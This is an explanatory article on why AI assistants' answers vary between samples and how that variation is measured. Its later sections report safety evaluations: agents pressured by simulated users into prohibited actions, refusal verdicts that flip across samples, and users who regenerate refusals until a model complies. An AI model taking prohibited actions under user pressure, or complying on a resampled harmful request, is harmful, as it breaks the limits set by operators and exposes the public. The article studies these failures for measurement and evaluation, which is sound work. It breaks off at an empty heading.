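# When an AI assistant's answers should vary between samples and when they should not

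## How a model's answers come to vary, and how variation is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An assistant can give different answers to the same question. Often only the wording differs. Sometimes the substance does too, as when one user gets help with a request and the next gets a refusal, or when two people with the same savings receive different advice about shares. But most people would be disappointed to get the same poem or dog's name every time they asked for one. How much an assistant's answers should vary therefore depends on the request, and deciding this requires some knowledge of where the variation comes from and a way to measure it.

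### From probabilities to a response

Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the software draws a special stop token or the response reaches a length limit. One complete response is called a sample, and resampling means generating another response to the same prompt.

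Two samples rarely match exactly, even when the model is nearly certain at every step, because small uncertainties build up quickly over many steps. If one token has a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the chance that a sample contains the most likely token at every step is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%. The chance that two samples match from start to finish is about 2%.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one again. For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum (0.46) gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature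 2 the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one. At exactly 0 the software skips the draw and takes the top token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p.

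Temperature acts on tokens, and raising it usually makes whole answers more varied too. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models named destinations for six combinations of airport and persona. In all six, the answers became more spread out as temperature rose, and the five most frequent destinations made up a smaller share of them.

Greedy decoding does not always return the model's most probable answer. If the first token of the answer to a yes-or-no question is "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with 0.35 and "Never" with 0.25, then 60% of samples at temperature 1 answer in the negative, but greedy decoding always answers "Yes".

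The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed and the same probabilities produce the same draws, and so the same text. Answers differ because each request normally gets a new seed. Some serving software lets developers fix the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed for each request, so that a developer can reproduce a response even at a temperature above zero. Greedy decoding involves no draws, so the seed should make no difference.

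### Why greedy decoding still gives different texts

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), evaluations, regression tests and set-ups in which one model grades another all rely on greedy decoding being reproducible. In practice it often isn't, because of rounding.

Computers store most values with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The digits lost depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. In the post, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

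Thinking Machines attributes the variation in rounding mainly to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its routines split up their sums differently for small and large batches, so the rounding for one user's request depends slightly on how busy the server is. The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user can see or control that set. A popular alternative explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, do many additions in parallel and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this as the main cause because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits each time, and the operations that turn a prompt into scores almost never depend on which core finishes first.

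The differences are in the last digits and usually change nothing, but they matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If a change in the third decimal place reverses their order, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the text can then differ because each later token depends on the earlier ones. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) found support for this account in six models. The gap between the top two scores, relative to the disturbance between them, mostly distinguished the steps where the token changed from the steps where it stayed the same, whereas the rounding error accumulated across a model's layers did not.

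Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The share of prompts affected varies greatly with the set-up. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), running prompts in batches of four instead of singly changed 104 of 150 greedy outputs (69.3%) within 128 tokens. When Du changed the numerical precision (the number of digits the hardware keeps), between 49% and 100% of prompts diverged. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five batch arrangements on the small model Qwen3-8B. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58, while batches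 of 32 and 128 matched the run on its own. A single prompt cannot give a rate, but the result shows that a bigger batch does not always cause a bigger deviation.

All of these figures count any change in the text, however trivial. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, also checked whether the decision changed. When they reran open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding, only 12 to 58% of the responses were byte-for-byte identical. The verdict, refusal or not, flipped in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases, and flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so a summary score would barely have changed. They attribute the changes to batch composition. The flip rate is less certain for ordinary use because the study used requests disguised with altered characters, and because a second language model judged the refusals, so some flips may have come from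 the judge. Even so, the verdicts changed far less often than the texts.

Engineers can remove the rounding noise, but doing so slows the server. When Thinking Machines replaced the server's routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Du's method recomputes the final scores at higher precision only when the top two are close. It raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and added roughly 4% more delay, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and up, which busy servers routinely exceed. Outputs can also differ between types of GPU, so *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) distinguishes how often the output changes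 between GPU types with the seed fixed from how often it changes between seeds on one GPU. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so any changes between seeds on one GPU are noise from batching and scheduling.

### Models that do not offer temperature zero

A growing number of models do not let users choose greedy decoding. Most of them are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and top-p settings from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, requests to that Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Kimi, a Chinese model provider, does not let users change the temperature of kimi-k2.6.

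Anyone who builds on these models has to accept the effects of sampling or control them by other means, and the effects can be sizeable. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, which also does not let users set the temperature to zero. The researchers submitted real people's requests for financial advice five times each, and a second model converted the advice into amounts. For the median person, the standard deviation across the five answers was $3,220 for recommended annual spending and 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of equities. When the researchers kept the advice fixed and repeated only the conversion, those figures fell to $335 and 1.6 points, so most of the spread came from the advice itself.

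### Identical text, a stable distribution, a stable verdict

"Consistent" can mean at least three things, and Joshi and colleagues give each a name. Bitwise determinism means identical text on every run. Distributional reproducibility means that single responses may differ but their proportions stay the same. For example, a model that recommends surgery in 30% of samples today also does so next week and under heavier load. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning or the outcome stays the same.

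A system can meet one of these goals and miss another. If a model refuses a certain request in exactly 10% of samples, week after week, its distribution is stable, but its decision to refuse or comply still varies between samples. Giving every user the same seed makes the text for that prompt identical, but the underlying 10% probability of refusal remains. A user who adds a comma changes the probabilities slightly and may get the opposite decision.

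Thinking Machines treats nondeterminism as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues object that identical output is the wrong default, because a single greedy response hides the range of a model's behavior, including rare dangerous completions that appear only under repeated sampling. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Routines that always add numbers in the same order remove rounding differences without affecting sampling. If each request also has its own seed, a developer can draw a thousand varied responses and reproduce any one of them. The objection is a good reason not to test a model on only one greedy response per prompt, but it is a weak argument against reproducible arithmetic.

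### Measuring how much answers differ

Because wording changes so often, the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of whether users get different answers. The first step is to sort responses into answer classes, which are groups of responses that count as the same for the purpose at hand. One class might contain all refusals, or all responses that name the same city. If only the city of Feynman's birth matters, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" belong to the same class, and all 1,000 responses agree. If the borough matters, they split 992 to 8.

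Let p₁, p₂, … pₖ be the shares of samples that fall into each of k classes for one prompt. Answer entropy, in bits, is

*H* = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

It is zero when every sample falls into one class and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all k classes are equally likely. Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the effective number of answers, 2 to the power *H*: the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. The disagreement rate is the chance that two independent samples fall into different classes:

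*D* = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each squared term is the chance that both samples land in that class, so the sum is the chance that they agree.

Suppose a model gives one answer in 90% of samples and another in 10%. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The effective number of answers is 2 to the power 0.47, or about 1.4. The disagreement rate is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 18%. This means nearly one in five pairs of users gets conflicting answers, which a developer who reads "90% consistent" may not expect.

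| Shares of the answer classes | Answer entropy (bits) | Effective number | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 99%, 1% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 50%, 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 70%, and thirty answers at 1% each | 2.35 | 5.1 | 51% |
| 25% each for four answers | 2 | 4 | 75% |

In the table, an even split and a 70% favourite with a long tail have almost equal disagreement rates, but their effective numbers are 2 and 5.1 because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. One number is therefore not enough. The disagreement rate is more useful when the concern is two colleagues receiving opposite verdicts, while entropy is a better guide to the range of ideas a model offers. Neither suits amounts of money very well, since $40,000 and $40,100 would count as different answers unless someone first groups the amounts into bands. The standard deviation,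 which Choukhmane and colleagues used, fits that case better.

These measures describe one prompt under fixed settings, and averaging them over many prompts can mislead. The flip rate that Zhang and colleagues report is in effect a disagreement rate averaged over prompts. An average of 2% could mean that every prompt splits 99 to 1, or that 4% of prompts split evenly and the rest never vary. The two cases need very different fixes. Pooling the responses before computing entropy is even more misleading. If a model always refuses half the prompts and always answers the other half, its answer entropy is zero on each prompt, but the pooled entropy is one bit. The shares are also only estimates, and a handful of samples will tend to miss rare answers.

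### Differences of wording and differences of answer

Papers on training often use "entropy" to mean token entropy, a different quantity that applies the same formula to the next-token probabilities at each position in a response and averages over positions. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked token entropy while training a mathematics model with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a checker marks as correct. Token entropy fell sharply during ordinary training, and models with lower token entropy gave less diverse responses. It was only weakly linked to accuracy on a given prompt.

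Token entropy can overstate or understate how much a model's answers differ between users. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and begins its response with "Paris", "It", "The" or "France's" with equal probability, but always goes on to name Paris. The first token has 2 bits of entropy, although the answer has none. Now suppose a 200-token response begins with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the first token determines all the later ones. The average entropy is only 1/200 of a bit per token, yet two users get opposite answers half the time.

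An identity ties the two together. Add up the token entropies along a response, average over responses, and the total is the entropy of the whole text. Because the text determines the answer class, that total splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the text = answer entropy + entropy of the wording once the answer is fixed

All of the entropy is in the second part in the Paris example and in the first part in the yes-or-no example. Token entropy combines the two parts, which is one reason it is a poor target for how much an assistant's answers should vary.

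### Variety inside one response and variety between responses

The measures so far compare one response with another, but a single response can also contain variety. Suppose two assistants know the same five good restaurants in a town. When asked where to eat, the first lists all five, in the same words, to everyone. Its answer entropy is zero, although each user gets five options. The second names one of the five, chosen at random with equal probability. Its answer entropy is 2.3 bits, and two users get different recommendations 80% of the time, but each user sees only one option.

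The same contrast arises with a disputed question. An assistant can set out three positions in every response, or it can argue for one of the three at random. A person who asks once can't detect the second pattern. Researchers can miss it too if they pool their data. If they combine the restaurant names from a few hundred responses, they will find the same five names in about equal numbers for both assistants. They can tell the two assistants apart only if they record which response each name came from.

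## What decides whether variation is wanted

Entropy and disagreement rates measure how much an assistant's answers vary. Whether a high or low figure is good depends on what the user wants, and sometimes on who else is asking.

### The case for always giving the best answer

The simplest case is one person who wants one answer. Suppose a user asks which of two years an old photograph dates from, and the evidence gives a 60% chance of 1931 and a 40% chance of 1932. Over many questions like this, an assistant that always picks the likelier year is right 60% of the time. An assistant that samples its answer with those same probabilities is right only 52% of the time. It says "1931" 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, which gives 36%, and it says "1932" 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, which adds 16%.

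More generally, let *v(a)* be the expected value to the user of answer *a*, and let *q(a)* be the probability that the assistant gives it. The expected value of sampling is the sum of *q(a)v(a)* over all answers. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest *v(a)*, and it equals the largest only if every answer the assistant might give ties for best.

With two possible answers, of which the likelier has probability *p*, sampling lowers the chance of being right by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*):

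| Probability of the likelier answer | Right if always chosen | Right if sampled | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1 |

With two candidate answers, sampling loses the most accuracy when the more likely one has a probability of 75%. The loss can be larger with more candidates. If one answer has a probability of 40% and twelve others have 5% each, always choosing the most likely answer is right 40% of the time, while sampling is right 19% of the time.

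The answer most likely to be true is not always the best one to give. If two medicines are 60% likely to be safe together, the assistant should advise the user to check with a pharmacist before combining them. The argument also depends on the probabilities being accurate. An assistant that always answers "1932" is consistent but right only 40% of the time. An assistant can express its doubts and still be consistent if it tells every user "probably 1931, but possibly 1932". That response is more useful than a sampled year, because a user who sees only one year can't tell that the assistant might have named the other.

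### Where the argument breaks down

Variety helps a user who will compare several drafts and can tell which is right. Suppose the user can recognize the right year, perhaps from a car in the photograph. Two identical drafts contain the right year 60% of the time, two independent samples contain it 76% of the time, and two drafts written to give different years always contain it. Asking for different drafts therefore works better here than sampling twice. A user who can't recognize the right year and picks one of the two different drafts at random gets it only half the time.

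Some users ask for a random choice. Someone who asks an assistant to roll a die expects each face to come up equally often. Any single "4" is a valid roll, but an assistant that always answers "4" has failed.

The argument can also fail because of other people. A tip about a small restaurant gets worse if thousands of people follow it. When several people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery may be the fairest way to decide.

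Finally, variation can help when a model is still learning which answers are good. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to one prompt, score them, and make the better ones more likely. If the responses are identical, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A company could experiment on live users in the same way, but some people would get worse answers so that later users could get better ones. That may be acceptable when comparing two explanations of fractions, but it is hard to justify for advice about a drug overdose.

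When several answers are equally good, variation does no harm, but it helps the user only if one of the other conditions also applies. If a user asks for any Spanish-speaking country, for example, Peru is as good an answer as Chile.

### Eight kinds of request

An assistant has to work out from the prompt what kind of request it has received. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into eight categories and defines, for each one, what would make two responses meaningfully different to a user. Each definition serves as a rule for sorting responses into answer classes.

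| Category | Example prompt | What counts as a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers, one requested | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | A different option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method with the same result |
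| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | A different solution strategy |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements, such as plot, genre or setting |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view or perspective |

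The categories range roughly from answers anyone can check to answers nobody can check. Part of an answer can vary while the rest stays fixed, as in the divisor question. One response might list all nine divisors of 196. Another might factor 196 into 2² × 7², add one to each exponent and multiply, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. A student may learn from seeing both methods, but the result has to be nine each time.

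Prompts that look alike can belong in different categories. One of the two prompts about Spanish-speaking countries calls for a single answer, while the other allows about twenty. The first is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country by population and Argentina is the largest by area. If an assistant names each country half the time, every user gets only half of the answer. It would do better to give both countries, with the measure for each, in every response.

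Jain and colleagues warn that a model that varies its answer to a historical question may misrepresent what happened, and that a model that varies the wrong things in fiction may tell the same story arc every time. When they tested how well models assign prompts to the categories, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the reference labels on 82%, 84% and 86% of prompts, and two small open models agreed on 56% and 46%. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but even an error rate of one prompt in six would be a serious problem for any system that sets variation by category.

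Some of the difficulty is that a prompt can fit more than one category. Jain and colleagues compared their categories with published lists of what people use ChatGPT and Claude for. Every text-based use matched at least one category, but many matched several. "Practical guidance", for example, can be an open-ended problem or a request for advice.

### Whether people notice the same differences

Jain and colleagues also ran a small user study in which 22 annotators judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs from GPT-4o were the same or different. Half judged whether a user would find the responses meaningfully different, and the other half applied the criterion for the prompt's category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the criteria mostly match the differences that people notice without help.

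The researchers then gave the same criteria to three language models, whose verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the unaided annotators. Embedding distance, a common automatic measure that turns each response into a list of numbers and compares the lists, reached 0.78, and a measure based on shared vocabulary reached 0.63. The paper's introduction has slightly different figures, 0.93 for the language models and 0.81 for embeddings, but the order is the same.

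The judges' advantage over embeddings was clearest for questions with one correct answer, where all three judges matched the majority on every pair. Embeddings scored only 0.43, presumably because two wordings of the same fact can have quite different embeddings. In creative writing, embeddings scored 0.79, higher than two of the three judges, which scored 0.67 and 0.74. People also found creative writing the hardest to judge, and any two annotators agreed only 74% of the time. A developer who wants to measure variety in stories therefore has less reason to prefer the judges.

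These results come from only five prompts and 15 pairs per category. A judge that was wrong on one pair in ten would still match all 15 about a fifth of the time. Jain and colleagues left out the problems with a checkable solution because the annotators lacked the mathematical training.

The annotators judged whether two responses differed, but nobody asked them whether they wanted the responses to differ. The study supports the rules for sorting responses into answer classes. The researchers' reasons for thinking that gift ideas should vary and facts should not are plausible, but the study did not test them.

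### Several goals in one request

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, starts from the goals behind a request and groups them into four contexts:

| Context | Goal | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | Answers that diverge from the truth |
| Interactional | Usefulness, engagement and novelty | Predictable or repetitive output |
| Societal | Fair representation of people and cultures | Output that keeps to one dominant group or stereotype |
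| Safety | Robust limits on behavior | Any departure from safe behavior, however the user phrases the request |

The societal context adds another exception to the argument for a single best answer. Suppose a model makes the surgeon a man in every story whose prompt leaves the question open. No single story is a problem, but someone who read a thousand of them would never see a woman in the role. Dhingra calls this erasure. It is a property of the whole set of responses, so choosing the best response to each prompt separately won't prevent it.

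For safety, Dhingra expects a model to keep refusing prohibited content when a user paraphrases the request, translates it or presents it as role-play. This is a stricter requirement than consistency between samples, because a model could refuse on every sample of one prompt and still comply when the request is reworded.

On personalization, Dhingra argues that different users should get different conversations, suited to their aims and history, while each user should get responses consistent with the preferences they have already shown. Sampling doesn't achieve this, because the differences it produces don't depend on who is asking.

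Dhingra's scheme can handle prompts that don't fit neatly into one category because several goals can apply at once. The main example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The epistemic goal requires the model to keep to verified medical facts, including drug interactions. The safety goal requires it to leave out dangerous doses and harmful advice every time. The interactional goal calls for a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. A good response therefore keeps the facts and safeguards fixed but offers several options.

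The variety in this example is within one response, as with the earlier list of five restaurants. An assistant could give every user the same list of suitable treatments and still meet all three goals, but it would not meet them if it recommended only medication to one user and only physiotherapy to the next. The treatments listed may reasonably vary a little between samples, since no short list covers them all, but each user still needs a real choice.

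Responses should vary much less in whether they include a safety warning than in which gentle exercise they suggest. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question and every response mentions opioid painkillers, but only 95% warn against taking them with alcohol. Then 500 people miss the warning. If 95% of responses suggest walking and the rest suggest swimming, the responses disagree just as often, but hardly anyone is worse off.

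### Fixing one layer and freeing another

Some parts of an answer to the pain question should vary more than others. It is useful to separate these parts: whether the assistant helps at all, what facts it states, what warnings it gives, which options it offers, and how it words them. A developer can then fix some parts and let others vary.

The identity that splits a text's entropy between answer and wording extends to any number of layers:

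entropy of the text = entropy of the decision to help + entropy of the facts and warnings, given that decision + entropy of the options, given both + entropy of everything else, given all of these

Aiming for zero in the first two terms doesn't limit the last two, but a low temperature tends to reduce all four. It would make the warnings more reliable, but it would also make the examples and phrasing more repetitive.

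The warnings in a medical answer depend on the treatments it suggests. A response that suggests ibuprofen should mention the risks to the stomach and kidneys, while one that suggests an exercise program needs different cautions. If the suggested treatments vary between samples, the warnings have to vary with them, but every sample should include the warnings that apply to each treatment it suggests.

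Dhingra similarly allows two programs to look different as long as both run and produce the same correct result. The two frameworks seem to disagree about reasoning. Dhingra counts variation in the steps of a solution as a risk, because some chains of reasoning end in contradictions or wrong answers, while Jain and colleagues count different solution methods as useful variety. The disagreement largely disappears once we separate valid methods from invalid steps. The two ways of counting the divisors of 196 are both sound, and a student loses nothing by seeing either, but a third method that gives eight is wrong.

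Layers don't settle every conflict, because two goals can apply to the same part of an answer. Dhingra gives the example of a medical response that leaves out the patient's age and race. The omission may avoid stereotypes, but it can also make a diagnosis less accurate. The framework can be used to identify such conflicts but includes no method for resolving them, and Dhingra describes the four contexts as illustrative. The paper is a conceptual proposal, with no experiment showing that users are better off when developers follow the framework.

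### What developers' policies say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. These documents discuss consistency mostly as predictability, meaning that people can tell in advance what a model will do.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, generally favors good judgment over clear rules. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, to which judgment can adapt. The constitution reserves rules mainly for cases where errors are serious enough to make predictability critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last reason applies directly to resampling, because a user who can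 regenerate a refusal until the model complies has that incentive.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also gives a small example of variety within one response. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that apply when a user or developer has not stated a preference. OpenAI uses the defaults to make behavior predictable at scale. Tone and style can adapt to the context without anyone asking, but truthfulness and objectivity can change only on an explicit instruction, and OpenAI says that they should not "quietly drift". This resembles the idea of layers, since the manner of an answer can vary while the facts stay the same.

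According to the same post, specific guidance can reduce variation across similar prompts. For gray areas, OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations, such as whether an action is reversible, and worked examples that usually lie near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Verdicts are also most likely to change between samples in borderline cases, so the quality of these examples matters.

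OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, organizing the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what OpenAI wants in difficult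 cases. If he is right, the new examples will do little to make a model's verdicts more consistent in the cases where they vary most.

A model can rely more on judgment without varying more between samples. Judgment is valuable because it responds to circumstances, and those don't change when a user sends the same prompt again. A model that helps a nurse with a question about lethal doses and turns away an anonymous user may be exercising judgment, but nothing about the situation explains why it would help the nurse on one sample and refuse on the next.

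Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI has, however, measured the repeatability of correct answers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it evaluated o3-pro in June 2025 with a "4/4 reliability" test, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. Two models with the same average accuracy of 90% can score differently on this test. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt would pass about 66% of the questions, while a model that always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest would pass 90%.

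## Refusals and safety judgments

When a request might be harmful, there are good reasons for an assistant's decision to help or refuse to be the same on every sample. One is fairness. Suppose two parents ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and one gets a list while the other gets a refusal. Nothing justifies the difference, because they sent the same words for the same purpose. Consistency also lets people plan. A company that runs a poison-advice service on a model needs to know that the model will answer such questions, and a safety tester who sees a model refuse needs to know that it will also refuse the public. Finally, a small chance of failure on one attempt can become a large chance of at least one failure over many attempts.

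### How small failure rates add up

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An outcome that occurs in 5% of samples has a 40% chance of occurring at least once in ten independent samples, and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 63% over a thousand samples, and a thousand is very few for an assistant with millions of users.

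The formula applies to a single prompt. Applied to the average failure rate over many prompts, it gives only an upper limit on the share that will fail at least once, because failures may be concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose a model fails on 5% of samples across 100 prompts. If every prompt has a 5% failure rate, about 40 of them will fail at least once in ten attempts. If five prompts always fail and the other 95 never do, only five will fail, regardless of the number of attempts. The model produces about 50 harmful answers per 1,000 samples in both cases, but testing each prompt once would find all the bad prompts only in the second.

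Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured how failures accumulate in AI agents, which act through tools such as file stores and payment systems. In each test case, a simulated user pressed the agent to do something the scenario's rules prohibited. The researchers ran each case up to ten times and calculated the share of cases in which the agent took a prohibited action at least once. The table compares their results for two models with the formula.

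| Runs | Formula at 5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Formula at 3% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 26% | 11% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than those the formula gives, so some cases must be much riskier than others. Even so, ten runs exposed more than three times as many vulnerable cases as one run. Some of the variation came from the simulated user, which chose each message in response to what the agent had just done, so the conversations also differed from run to run.

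### How often verdicts change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) looked at single responses to harmful requests, using 876 prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model sorted these into refusals, full compliance, and partial answers that gave limited information with caveats.

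Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that received the most common verdict. A prompt with 17 refusals and three partial answers scores 0.85. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, and counts a flip if the 20 verdicts are not all the same. All results below use Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

| Model | Mean stability index | Prompts with a flip | Unstable prompts | Refusal rate |
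|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Gemma had the most stable verdicts and the lowest refusal rate, and Larsen suggests there may be a trade-off between stability and caution. Four models are too few to establish this. Llama refused almost as rarely as Gemma, but its verdicts flipped on 50% more prompts.

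Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 9.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 19.6% at temperature 1. Larsen calls these figures flip rates in one place and shares of unstable prompts in another, but they roughly double under either definition. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to GPU rounding. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen thinks this is because the higher temperature produced less coherent text that didn't address the request, so it isn't evidence of greater safety.

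Requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics and passages from books, were among the least stable. One such request got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 samples, so two of those responses picked at random have a 59% chance of receiving different verdicts. The instability is understandable, because quoting a line or two from a song is often fine but reproducing the whole song usually isn't, so the right answer depends on how much text the model gives. Surface features of the wording predicted instability only moderately well. A classifier that used them ranked an unstable prompt above a stable one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

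### Why the flip rates overstate the problem

The chance that two users get different verdicts is much lower than the headline figure of 18 to 28%, because a single odd response among 20 counts as a flip. If a model departs from its usual verdict on 2% of samples for some prompt, 20 samples have a 33% chance of including at least one departure. The stability index gives a better idea of the risk to users, because the disagreement rate can't be more than twice the gap between the index and 1. That limit is 7% for Gemma and about 12% for the two Qwen models.

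Even these limits are too high for most real settings, because Larsen pooled four temperatures. An assistant normally runs at one temperature, so its users would not see the differences between responses at 0 and at 1.

The figures also depend on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rises from 27.3% to 32%. The two judges gave the same verdict on 89% of the 35,040 responses that Larsen compared. A judge's mistakes can make the model appear to flip when its behavior hasn't changed. If a judge mislabelled 1% of responses at random, 18% of stable prompts would appear to flip at least once in 20 samples. Judges probably repeat their mistakes on similar texts, which would reduce the effect, but the flip rate alone doesn't show how much of the flipping comes from the model.

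Many of Llama 3.1 8B's flips must also have been mild changes from a refusal to a cautious partial answer, because the model fully complied in only 5.9% of its responses and gave partial answers in 10.9%. Larsen acknowledges that larger models may behave differently from the small ones in the study.

### What counts as a failure

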